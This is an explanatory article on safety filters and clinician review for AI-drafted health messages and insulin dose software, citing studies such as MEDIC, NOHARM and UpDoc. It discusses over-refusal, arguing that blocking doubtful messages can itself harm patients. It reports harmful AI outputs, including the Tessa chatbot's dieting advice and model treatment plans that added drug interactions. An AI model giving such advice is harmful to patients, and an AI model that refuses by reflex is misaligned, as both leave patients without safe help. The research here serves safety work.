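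Haag and colleagues propose a similar limit on timing for uses where a badly chosen prompt could do more harm. Health professionals would define when the system must not send messages, and the language model could choose only among the remaining times. For example, a cardiologist might rule out exercise prompts for a week after a procedure, or whenever the patient has reported chest pain. The report of chest pain should also go straight to someone who can help.

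## Stopping, correcting or handing over an unsafe message

A cardiologist can rule out exercise prompts for a week after a procedure, but nobody can list every dangerous message in advance. So a messaging system also needs a *filter* that checks whether each drafted message may be sent, and a plan for messages that fail the check.

### What makes a message harmful

A filter has to assess a message by its likely effect on the patient who will receive it. By one workable definition, a message is harmful if acting on it would probably leave that patient worse off than another response the system could have given. Sending nothing also counts as a response, and is sometimes harmful.

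| Kind of harm | Example | What a filter needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | "Take two tablets" when the prescription is for one | The prescription |
| Right content, wrong person | "Eat more leafy greens" to someone on warfarin | The patient's drugs and diagnoses |
| Bad timing | "Time for your evening tablet" an hour after the patient took it | A record of doses |
| Omission | No alert when glucose falls to 58 mg/dL | A list of the messages the patient should get |

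In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, took its chatbot Tessa offline after users reported that it had recommended counting calories and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer a day than they burned. This is common advice for people who want to lose weight, but it can encourage the behaviour that makes someone with an eating disorder ill. Tessa's designers had written its answers in advance, but Cass, the company that ran it, had later added a feature that generated new ones. A filter for false or abusive statements would probably have passed the advice, because the danger depended on who was reading it.

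An earlier mistake in the records can also send a message to the wrong person. In July 2025 *Fortune* reported that a man in London had received an invitation to diabetic screening although he did not have diabetes. He had seen a doctor about tonsillitis, but an AI tool had written a summary for his medical record that listed diabetes and suspected heart disease. A staff member had noticed the mistake but got distracted and saved the wrong version. Software could have caught the error only by checking the invitation against independent evidence, such as a blood test or a prescription for a diabetes drug, because the invitation matched the record.

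### Block, correct or hand over

A system can respond to an unsafe draft in three ways. It can *block* the message and send nothing. It can *correct* the message by replacing it with a safe one that serves the same purpose. Or it can *hand over* the message, or the patient, to a clinician because software should not make the decision.

Blocking is the easiest option to build, and it works well for messages the patient can do without. It can cause harm when the patient needs the message. Suppose a patient has forgotten taking their dinner insulin and is about to take it again. The software drafts "You have already taken your dinner insulin. Don't take it again." The filter has a rule against telling people to skip insulin, which is sensible in general because missing insulin is also dangerous. It blocks the warning, the patient takes a second dose, and their glucose falls dangerously low overnight.

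Whether to block a flagged message depends on how likely the flag is to be right and on what each mistake would cost. If *p* is the probability that the message really is harmful, blocking is better than sending when

*p* × (harm if a bad message goes out) > (1 − *p*) × (harm if a good message does not)

Blocking a sound tip about vegetables does almost no harm, so even a doubtful flag justifies blocking it. With the insulin warning, sending an unsafe message and blocking a sound one both do great harm, so the software should look for an option other than sending or blocking.

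An app might draft the message "Eat more leafy greens" for the patient who has diabetes and takes warfarin. If the app blocks it, nothing bad happens that day, but the patient learns nothing and may read the same tip on a website tomorrow.

A correction takes more thought. A better version of the message is "Keep your usual amount of spinach, kale and other leafy greens. If you'd like more vegetables, try peppers or tomatoes." This still encourages vegetables and leaves the patient's vitamin K roughly where it was. "Avoid leafy greens" would replace a risk of clots with a risk of bleeding. "Eat more leafy greens, but check with your doctor" keeps the risky instruction and relies on the patient reading to the end.

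Hand-over is the right response if the patient has already changed their diet. The app could send the warfarin clinic a short note: "Takes warfarin. Reports a large spinach salad every day since Monday. Last INR test three weeks ago." The clinic can then decide whether to test sooner. The app should also tell the patient that it has contacted the clinic and what to do if nobody calls. If the note arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, the patient gets no more help over the weekend than if the app had only blocked the message. Every hand-over therefore needs a named recipient, a deadline and a backup.

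### Guardrails that steer instead of refusing

Developers often call a safety filter for a language model a *guardrail*. Most guardrails classify drafts as safe or unsafe and refuse the unsafe ones. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that refusing is not always safe. They borrow a fuller design from control engineering, with a monitor that predicts whether a proposed action will cause failure, a fallback policy that supplies a safer action, and a rule for switching to the fallback.

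The monitor relies on a quantity called the safety value:

*V* = max over policies π of [ min over times *t* of ℓ(*s*ₜ) ]

Here *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*, and ℓ is the margin, or distance from failure, which is negative once failure has occurred. A policy π is a way of choosing actions. Each policy has a smallest margin over time, and *V* is the largest of these values. If *V* is zero or more, at least one policy avoids failure.

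Suppose a patient's glucose is 90 mg/dL and falling, and failure means going below 70. The margin is then the glucose level minus 70. With made-up forecasts, the options might look like this:

| Option | Lowest glucose expected | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| "Try a short walk" | 52 | −18 |
| Send nothing | 61 | −9 |
| "Your glucose is falling. Take 15 grams of glucose now" | 78 | +8 |

A filter that can only block messages would stop the suggestion to walk. This would improve the margin from −18 to −9, but the patient would still end up too low. A filter with a fallback would send the third message instead. The same calculation can be used to decide when to hand over. If even the best message leaves a negative margin, the software should call somebody.

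Pandya and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to steer around obstacles, comparing their guardrail with one that could only refuse. The refusing guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it refused, and it completed no more journeys than a car with no guardrail. Adding a separately trained fallback hardly helped. The refusing guardrail's monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it raised the alarm when the car no longer had room to turn. A glucose alarm with a threshold of 55 also goes off too late.

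In the test closest to health messaging, the guardrail could only write advice to a simulated driver. Another language model played the driver and decided what to do.

| Simulated driver | Reached the goal alone | With advice | Failed alone | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

So a text can work as the fallback action even when someone else controls the outcome, though less well than direct steering. To persuade the driver who followed only urgent advice, the guardrail stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. It also intervened at 72% of the time steps. A patient who received urgent messages that often would soon develop alarm fatigue.

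The experiment tested only the wording, because the researchers gave the guardrail the correct steering action each time. When the guardrail had to classify steering actions itself, it detected only 56% of the unsafe ones, because it overestimated how well its fallback could recover. Training also requires a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in failure, and a patient who may or may not eat the glucose tablets is harder to simulate than a car on a flat surface.

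### Checking directions at Amazon Pharmacy

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrower system that Amazon Pharmacy has used on real prescriptions. Doctors send directions in shorthand, technicians retype them in plain English, and pharmacists check the result. When a pharmacist catches an error and sends it back, the pharmacy records a *near miss*. An error in the directions can be fatal, for example if a patient takes methotrexate capsules once a day instead of once a week.

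The system, MEDIC, drafts the plain directions for the technician. If a doctor writes "1 tab po qd for pain", it works like this:

1. Hundreds of hand-written rules expand the abbreviations, giving "1 tablet by mouth once daily for pain".
2. A small language model, DistilBERT, labels the dose, route, frequency and reason. It only labels words and cannot write new ones.
3. The program looks up the drug in a catalogue, fills in the missing verb and reassembles the parts: "Take 1 tablet by mouth once daily for pain".
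4. Five safety rules decide whether the technician sees the draft.

The program produces no draft if:

- a part contradicts the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet
- it finds two values for the same part, as in "one tablet in the morning and two before bedtime"
- there is a dose but no verb, for drugs that need one
- there is no frequency
- the drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose

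These rules check that a direction is complete and consistent, but checking whether the dose suits the patient remains the pharmacist's job.

Pais and colleagues had people review drafts for 1,200 prescriptions and count the errors that could have become near misses. They compared MEDIC with T5, a language model trained on 1.5 million pairs of original and finished directions, and with an early version of Claude given up to ten examples in its prompt. The best Claude setup produced 4.38 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC. In one case it added a bedtime dose of insulin, which could have been fatal. The Claude model dates from 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

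The comparison with T5 reveals more about filters. Overall, T5 had 1.51 times as many near misses as MEDIC. But MEDIC's safety rules had stopped it from answering about 20% of the cases, and on the other 80% T5 had only 0.58 times as many. If MEDIC made 100 errors, T5 made 151, of which 58 were on the cases that MEDIC answered and 93 on the cases it declined. T5's error rate on the declined cases was therefore about six times as high as on the rest. (This is approximate, because Amazon rounded the 80% for confidentiality and the ratios have wide margins of error.)

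MEDIC outperformed T5 because its safety rules stopped unsafe drafts, not because it wrote better ones. By the same figures, T5 with those rules would have made 42% fewer errors than MEDIC. T5's confidence scores could not have replaced the rules, because the scores stayed high even when T5 was wrong. Stopping a draft also causes little disruption in a pharmacy, where a technician can type the direction by hand. MEDIC's rules therefore block a draft and hand over the work in one step, which an app cannot do when nobody is on duty.

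T5 scored slightly higher than MEDIC on automatic measures of text similarity, so relying on those scores would have led to a different choice. But the scores barely change when "every 4 hours" becomes "every 12 hours".

MEDIC also checks what technicians type. It extracts the parts of the doctor's direction and the typed version and flags any difference in meaning. This could catch "daily" typed for "weekly", but not a doctor's own mistake in writing "daily", because the two versions would match. MEDIC flagged 95.1% of the errors in a set of past near misses. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that its performance differed in live use, and attribute this to human behaviour, system limits and poor data. The near misses also included only errors that a pharmacist had already caught, and errors that everybody missed may be harder to detect.

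After Amazon introduced MEDIC, near misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with the previous software (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy could have contributed. It is still some of the better evidence that this kind of filter reduces errors in practice.

### How often models' medical advice could do harm

Unlike a pharmacy's text, open-ended advice can't be compared with a prescription, so researchers need doctors to say what good advice would contain. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) listed 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists, and three doctors rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that doing it could. The benchmark counts an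 error as severe only if all three doctors agree.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wants to continue the drug. The stronger of two sample answers, from GPT-5.5, is to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. The weaker one, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, is to give the drug again, more slowly and with medicines to reduce the reaction. Both are fluent and organised, and a reader without medical training could easily prefer the weaker one because it respects her wishes.

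In results published in 2026, 20 language models and four clinical search tools risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools, which look up medical articles or guidelines before they answer, did best. All the systems did worse when researchers added irrelevant details. A hypothetical system that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

That 37% is good evidence against blocking every doubtful message, at least for patients like these, whose doctors were worried enough to ask a specialist. Blocking a tip about vegetables does much less harm.

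Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Strict marking may explain part of this, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Still, filters usually look for dangerous sentences, and a filter that deleted every bad recommendation would leave most of these errors in place.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether one model could correct another. Review helped only when the final reviewer was a strong model, and a weak one could make a good answer worse. Models from different companies working together did better than a model reviewing its own work by an average of 2.6 percentage points, probably because they make different mistakes.

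In a randomised study with 101 doctors, access to GPT-5.4 improved their treatment plans, but the plans still scored below those of many models working alone. The doctors often left out the model's good recommendations. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the ones the models produced alone. People can therefore err by ignoring a computer's good advice as well as by accepting whatever it proposes.

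A later benchmark, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), replaces the doctors with a panel of models. It collected 99,715 scores for 2,849 answers to medical questions, or 35 per answer. The paper cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients' questions were unsafe. It also cites a finding that model judges were each self-consistent but barely agreed with one another on absolute scores. Their agreement was about 0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

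The automatic grader in NOHARM did far better, agreeing with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. Its task was easier because it only had to decide whether an answer contained a particular action, such as cancelling the next infusion, and doctors had already rated how much that action mattered. A message filter could divide the work the same way, with doctors rating actions in advance and a model checking whether a message contains them. For example, "Does this message tell the patient to change how much spinach they eat?" is a better question for a model than "How harmful is this message, from 1 to 10?"

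### Repairs that add new conflicts

The corrected message about vegetables suggested tomatoes, which are high in potassium. That could be bad advice for a patient who also has advanced kidney disease and has to limit potassium. A correction is a new message, so it has to go through the same checks as the original.

*Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* provides evidence of this problem in treatment plans. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind NOHARM, gave four language models the cases of four patients with several diseases and asked for safer prescriptions. Each model worked in three ways: writing a plan directly, reasoning step by step as a single general practitioner, and playing a whole team. In the team, the general practitioner identified conflicts and called in specialists, who debated for up to five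 rounds. If they still disagreed, a mediator proposed a compromise.

One patient, a 70-year-old man with kidney disease and high blood pressure, had developed an irregular heartbeat. His five drugs did not interact with one another, but his aspirin conflicted with the stronger blood thinner he now needed. The table shows what the revised plans contained.

| Way of working | Plans that still had the original conflict | Plans with a new drug interaction |
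|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Single general practitioner | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Team of specialists | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Eight of the 12 plans added at least one interaction to a prescription that had none. Three of them solved the original problem but created a new one. For example, doctors often treat an irregular heartbeat with a beta blocker, but beta blockers can interact badly with diltiazem, which this patient was already taking.

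Another patient took warfarin and had been given an antibiotic that interacts with it. All four models failed to find the solution when they answered directly. With step-by-step reasoning, all four replaced the antibiotic with a suitable one that removed the interaction. The team did no better than the single agent on this case, and the researchers conclude that a single agent performs as well overall. Most errors were again omissions.

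Four cases are too few to estimate how often repairs go wrong, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Whatever the exact rate, a messaging system should compare every corrected message with the patient's full list of drugs, conditions and recent messages. If the second draft also fails, the system should send a message that a clinician has approved or hand over the case, because repeated rewriting could keep replacing one conflict with another.

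### Why most flags are false

Harmful messages should be rare in a well-designed system, so a filter has the same problem with false flags as a glucose alarm. Suppose a service sends 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
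| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are correct, a precision of 4.5%. The filter is 98% accurate, but a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

The filter raises 21 false flags for every real one. By the earlier rule, automatic blocking is worthwhile only if sending a harmful message is more than 21 times as bad as withholding a harmless one. This is easily true of walking suggestions but may not be true of low-glucose alarms, since the filter would silence 21 genuine alarms for each bad one it stopped.

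For half of its flags to be real, the filter would have to cut its false-flag rate from 2% to about 0.1% without missing more harmful messages. It may be easier to use the filter only on the kinds of messages most likely to be harmful. If 5,000 of the messages concern medicines and contain 80 of the harmful ones, the same filter would produce 76 real flags and about 98 false ones, so 44% of its flags would be real. But the 20 harmful messages among the other 95,000 would go out unchecked.

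A second check on the flagged messages could also help. If it kept 95% of the real flags and dismissed 90% of the false ones, about 90 real and 200 false flags would remain. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes.

Real filters can be much weaker than the one in this example. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built one for replies that a language model drafts to patients at Stanford Health Care, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. Their list of possible errors has 59 entries, from clinical mistakes to a lack of empathy. The better version of the filter also receives up to five similar past questions with the clinicians' replies.

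A doctor checked 100 of the drafts. With the past replies, the filter's recall for specific errors rose from 0.29 to 0.58 and its precision from 0.23 to 0.44, so it still missed 42% of the errors, and 56% of its flags were wrong. The task was harder than deciding whether a message is dangerous, because the filter had to name the exact type of error. But the researchers had chosen many drafts that the filter had flagged, and the doctor found errors in 57 of the 100. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, where errors are presumably less common.

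Past replies are useful for learning what a clinic normally tells patients. They cannot show that the usual reply is right for a particular patient, so a check against the prescription is still necessary.

### Clinicians as the last check

Most services that draft messages with a language model rely on a clinician to read each one before it goes out, and there is good evidence that this helps. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which a language model and a physician together found more medication errors than either did alone.

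Speech recognition errors may be easier to spot than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, while a language model's errors appear in smooth, confident prose. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) observed how nine eye surgeons in India handled drafts from GPT-4o. The surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a GPT-4o draft, and telling GPT-4o what to change. Other surgeons in the group then rated the answers without knowing which method had been used.

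| Method | Drafts changed | Average time | Answers rated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | No draft | 52 seconds | 14 of 144 |
| Editing the draft | 34 of 144 | 28 seconds | 7 of 144 |
| Instructing the model | 51 of 144 | 46 seconds | 5 of 144 |

The drafts made the answers safer on average. Surgeons writing from scratch wrote answers of about 90 characters, a quarter of the length of a typical draft, and left things out. One surgeon told a patient that complete bed rest was unnecessary and that they could resume daily activities, but didn't mention any precautions.

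The surgeons also let through advice they would not have given. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. A surgeon who normally recommends two weeks left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". Others corrected clear errors, such as a draft that said the operation involves no needles and another that required six hours of fasting when two were enough.

Sharma and colleagues did not plant errors in the drafts, so their study cannot show what share of dangerous drafts a reviewer would miss. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment that gives a better idea. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7%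 of images correctly when the suggested rating was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Reviewers of messages might do better than the radiologists, because checking a dose against a prescription is simpler than judging a mammogram by eye. But nearly a third of the later suggestions shown to the radiologists were wrong, which gave them many chances to become suspicious. A clinician who reads 500 good drafts before a bad one has far less reason to stay alert. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, points out that supervised drafting assumes reviewers will catch every critical error, and that people check less carefully under real-world time pressure.

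*For the record* explains that omissions may be hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Omissions were the most common severe error in NOHARM, so a clinician who only reads the draft may miss them.

AI-drafted replies can also add to clinicians' work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts they were offered. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports similarly low use in other pilots, and found that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000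 conversations in which drafts often missed the clinical context.

The kinds of questions patients asked can explain why these clinics edited drafts heavily and the eye surgeons edited them lightly. The surgeons answered general questions, for which a textbook answer is often adequate. Patients who write to their own clinic ask about their own test results and tablets, so a draft written without that information is obviously incomplete. The hardest drafts to review are probably those where the model has most of the patient's record but one drug is missing from it.

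At the surgeons' average of 28 seconds per draft, reading the 2,093 flagged messages in the earlier example would take about 16 hours. Checking each message against the patient's record would take longer.

### Making errors easier to see

Reviewers are more likely to catch an unsafe message if the screen shows the evidence for it alongside. For example, a clinician reviewing "Eat more leafy greens" could also see "Reason: glucose above target on five of the last seven days" and "Current drugs: warfarin, metformin". The clinician could then spot the conflict between leafy greens and warfarin without having to remember to open the drug list.

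Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, tested a design in which a language model turns a patient's readings, drug list and conversations into a draft report. The report covers what happened, why it matters and what to do next. Each section appears beside a chart of the data it describes, and the doctor can edit any sentence in place. If data are missing, the draft must include a note of the gap instead of a guess.

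The software also marks a case as urgent if the patient has missed an essential check, such as a daily blood pressure reading for someone with high blood pressure, even if the other signs are good. This rule does not depend on the model detecting a problem, but it could produce many false alarms because people often skip readings for harmless reasons. A clinic could reduce these by sending the patient a reminder first and escalating only if the reading still does not arrive.

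Three doctors reviewed 24 reports with this system. They changed about 8% of the text on average and found one minor safety concern. They rated the reports about as good as their own, which typically took them 15 minutes or more to write. But they did not feel that the system saved them time. They remained responsible for every sentence, so they checked each one. The study included no planted errors, so it cannot show that the charts helped the doctors catch any.

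A service could measure how often reviewers miss errors by adding a few messages with known errors to the review queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. If reviewers miss a third of the planted errors, the service should assume that they miss about a third of real errors of the same kind, and should not treat their approval as proof that a message is safe.

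Other changes reduce the number of decisions reviewers make. Software can skip drafts for messages that need no reply, mark the words that differ from an approved template, and require the reviewer to confirm the dose separately instead of approving the whole text with one click. A short checklist for each type of message can help reviewers notice omissions. The checklist for food advice might include whether the patient takes warfarin, has kidney disease or has a food allergy. Software can fill in most of these items from the patient's record and leave the clinician only those where the record is blank.

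## Insulin dose advice by message, and the rules for such software

Many people who start insulin need a new dose every few days, so clinicians cannot easily approve every message. For type 2 diabetes, doctors usually begin with *basal insulin*, a long-acting kind that people inject once a day to control glucose overnight and between meals. The right dose varies a lot from person to person, so doctors start low and raise it in steps, a process called *titration*.

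Titration by message can form a complete control loop. Each day before breakfast, the patient measures their glucose and reports the number. A rule compares it with the target and computes the next dose, and a message gives the patient that dose. The patient, rather than a pump, injects it in the evening, and the next morning's reading reflects the result.

### A week of doses

Two American associations of endocrinologists published a titration rule in 2015, which the Indian guideline *RSSDI clinical practice recommendations for the management of type 2 diabetes mellitus* reprints:

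| Glucose (mg/dL) | Change to the daily dose |
|---|---|
| Fasting, above 180 | Add 4 units |
| Fasting, 140 to 180 | Add 2 units |
| Fasting, 110 to 139 | Add 1 unit |
| Below 70 | Cut by 10% to 20% |
| Below 40 | Cut by 20% to 40% |

The rule allows an increase every two or three days. Suppose a patient takes 20 units each evening, and the software applies the rule every third day to the average of the last three readings. With made-up readings, a week could look like this:

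| Day | Fasting glucose | What the software does | Evening dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 196 | Waits | 20 |
| Tuesday | 188 | Waits | 20 |
| Wednesday | 183 | Average is 189, so adds 4 | 24 |
| Thursday | 158 | Waits | 24 |
| Friday | 149 | Waits | 24 |
| Saturday | 64 | Low reading, so cuts the dose | 21 |
| Sunday | 118 | Waits | 21 |

On Saturday the three-day average is 124, which would normally add a unit. That would raise the dose on a day when the patient's glucose was too low, so the software has to check for low readings before it calculates an average. Rounding can also make a dose cut too small. A 10% cut from 24 units gives 21.6, and rounding that to 22 would cut the dose by only 8%.

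A patient whose glucose is 64 at breakfast needs an immediate message as well as a smaller dose in the evening, because the smaller dose will not treat the current low. The message could be "Your glucose is low. Take 15 grams of glucose now and test again in 15 minutes."

Other published rules would give different doses. The American Diabetes Association's *Intensifying Injectable Therapy in Type 2* (2024) gives the example of adding 2 units every three days. After a low, it recommends looking for the cause and cutting the dose by 10% to 20% only if there is no clear reason. Someone who skipped dinner may only need to eat, but software that receives only the number 64 has no information about the missed meal. *Practical guidance on the initiation, titration, and switching of basal insulins* suggests using either the average or the lowest of three readings. The lowest is more cautious because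 an average can hide one low reading behind two high ones.

All these rules can raise the dose too far when a patient stops injecting. Each new dose is the old dose plus a correction, so the current dose is the starting dose plus all past corrections, much like the integral term in a pump's controller. If the actuator stops working, the error persists and the controller keeps raising its output, which engineers call *windup*. Suppose the patient stops injecting, tells nobody, and has readings of about 200 for nine days. The rule adds 4 units three times, taking the dose from 20 to 32. When the patient starts injecting again, they take 60% more insulin than before. A 20% limit on each change would not prevent this, because the three steps are increases of 20%, 17% and 14%. The software therefore has to check whether the patient took the earlier doses before it raises the next one.

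### Texts from software, doses from a nurse

The Mobile Insulin Titration Intervention, or MITI, automates only part of the loop. *The Mobile Insulin Titration Intervention (MITI) for Insulin Adjustment* (Levy, Moynihan and colleagues, 2015) reports a test with 61 patients at Bellevue Hospital in New York, most of them without health insurance. Every weekday morning, software texted the patients in one group to ask for their fasting glucose. A nurse checked the replies each weekday and phoned anyone with a reading below 80 or above 400 mg/dL. On Thursdays the nurse applied a written algorithm to the week's readings and phoned patients with their new doses.

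The trial's protocol, *The Mobile Insulin Titration Intervention (MITI) for Insulin Glargine Titration* (2015), describes the call as a balance between automated instructions and a personal appointment. The call let patients discuss their treatment without travelling to the clinic.

Within 12 weeks, 29 of 33 patients in the text group (88%) reached their optimal dose, compared with 10 of 27 (37%) who had the usual clinic visits. Patients answered 84% of the texts. On most days the nurse spent a minute or less reading the replies, and on Thursdays about 7 to 11 minutes per patient. Three patients in the text group and two in the clinic group had mild low blood sugar.

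These results depend on a lenient definition of "optimal dose". Patients met it by having one fasting reading between 80 and 130 mg/dL or by reaching the highest dose that was safe for them. Levy, Orzeck-Byrnes and colleagues (2018), in *Transition of a Text-Based Insulin Titration Program From a Randomized Controlled Trial*, explain that the lowest reading limits how far basal insulin can safely rise, so one reading in the range is a reason to stop increasing the dose. That is a sensible stopping rule, but patients can meet this measure of success through day-to-day variation. Someone with a 10% chance of a reading in the range on any morning has a 79% chance of at least one in three weeks of weekday readings.

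HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, fell by 1.9 percentage points in the text group and 1.8 in the usual-care group. This comparison isn't reliable either, because half of the usual-care patients had no second test. When two New York clinics later adopted MITI as routine care, 95 of 113 patients reached their optimal dose, in 24 days on average. Their average HbA1c fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, still far above the usual goal of about 7%. Many of these patients probably needed mealtime insulin or other treatment as well.

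MITI also depended on office hours. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Implementation of a Mobile Insulin Titration Intervention* reports that patients who texted in the evening or at the weekend got an automatic reply saying there was "no one available to review this text at this time". Someone who texts a reading of 52 on a Saturday morning needs sugar. Even without a nurse, the software could recognise a low number and reply with instructions for treating it.

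### A voice assistant that gives the dose

In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023), Nayak, Vakili and colleagues tested daily insulin dosing without a nurse. They randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes at Stanford University's clinics to a voice assistant or usual care for eight weeks. A clinician first chose each patient's starting dose, target range and titration rule on a website. The patient then spent about two minutes a day talking to an Amazon smart speaker, reporting their glucose and recent insulin use. The software applied the rule, and the speaker told the patient the dose.

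| Result over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients with controlled glucose | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Average change in fasting glucose | −46 mg/dL | +23 mg/dL |
| Insulin adherence | 83% | 50% |
| Mild lows | 11 | 10 |

Patients in both groups saw a diabetes clinician 1.3 times on average, so the extra dose changes came from the software. It made about 117 of these changes, and no clinician approved them individually. When patients had mild low blood sugar, the software reduced their doses without help.

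The benefit probably came from frequent dose changes rather than from the voice. A nurse who phoned every few days might have done as well. The adherence figures are weaker evidence because they came from patients' logs, which people in usual care had to keep on an online form instead of by talking to a smart speaker. Patients who neglected the form may have taken more insulin than it showed, and may have had episodes of low blood sugar that they didn't record.

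The trial is better evidence that the method lowers glucose than that it is safe. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but only 16 people used the assistant, so the true risk over eight weeks could be as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level.

Dose software appears to help less when the comparison group also gets regular dosing help. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review from October 2026, describes a trial of ABC4D, which adapts mealtime doses for people with type 1 diabetes. ABC4D controlled glucose no better than a calculator that did not adapt. Participants accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's recommendations and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's. ABC4D's advice may have been poor, or participants may have distrusted good advice.

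*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of another system in type 2 diabetes. Glucose stayed in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% of the time in the comparison group. This met the trial's standard for showing that the system was no worse, which could be enough to justify using it where clinicians are scarce.

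### A cleared product with a language model

The Stanford assistant followed fixed rules throughout and did not use a language model. In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with language models that patients use directly (McGuireWoods, *A pathway for clinical AI developers opens*, 2026). The FDA had issued the clearance in December 2025 (FDA, 2025). Patients with type 2 diabetes report their glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin use by voice, chat or keypad, and the app returns instructions.

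The product has separate parts for talking and for clinical decisions, which the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists as a Conversation Service and Clinical Service. Steptoe's *The FDA cleared its first patient-facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the adjustment rule. Several safeguards apply:

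- By default, one adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20%.
- The software can raise the dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin and the clinician's settings.
- It can lower the dose daily, but repeated cuts trigger a review by the clinician.
- If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the software locks and advises the patient to seek medical attention.

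The software can cut doses faster than it can raise them because too much insulin can cause harm within hours, while slightly too little usually takes longer. Too little is still dangerous, which is one reason for the review after repeated cuts. The lock combines blocking with a hand-over, but it leaves the patient without a new dose, so the plan has to cover what to inject that evening if nobody at the clinic answers.

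UpDoc submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests for the clearance but did no clinical testing. The FDA concluded from the usability tests that patients and clinicians could operate the product safely. The titration rules are well established, so a new trial of them may have seemed unnecessary. But the submitted tests cannot show how accurately tired or frightened patients will report their readings to a chatbot over several months, or whether their glucose will improve.

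The FDA also approved a plan for future changes. UpDoc can add languages, new insulins and features such as carbohydrate counting without a new application if it stays within the plan's limits. One condition is that the dosing logic remains deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose, which rules out letting the language model choose the dose.

### Why the talking part does not set the dose

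The four systems below divide the work differently. SmartAdjust is the first automated dosing technology that the FDA cleared for type 2 diabetes.

| System | Collects the reading | Sets the dose | Tells the patient | Delivers the insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITI | Text message | Nurse with a written algorithm | Nurse, by phone | Patient |
| Stanford voice assistant | Smart speaker | Fixed rules | Smart speaker | Patient |
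| UpDoc | Conversation, keypad or linked glucose device | Fixed rules | App | Patient |
| SmartAdjust | Glucose sensor | Control algorithm | No message needed | Pump |

Developers can test a fixed rule far more thoroughly than a conversation. Whole-number readings from 20 to 600 mg/dL and doses from 1 to 50 units give 29,050 combinations of one reading and one dose, and a computer can check them all in seconds. Real rules use several readings, so they have many more combinations, but developers can still test every threshold. Patients can phrase a question in endless ways, so no test can cover every conversation.

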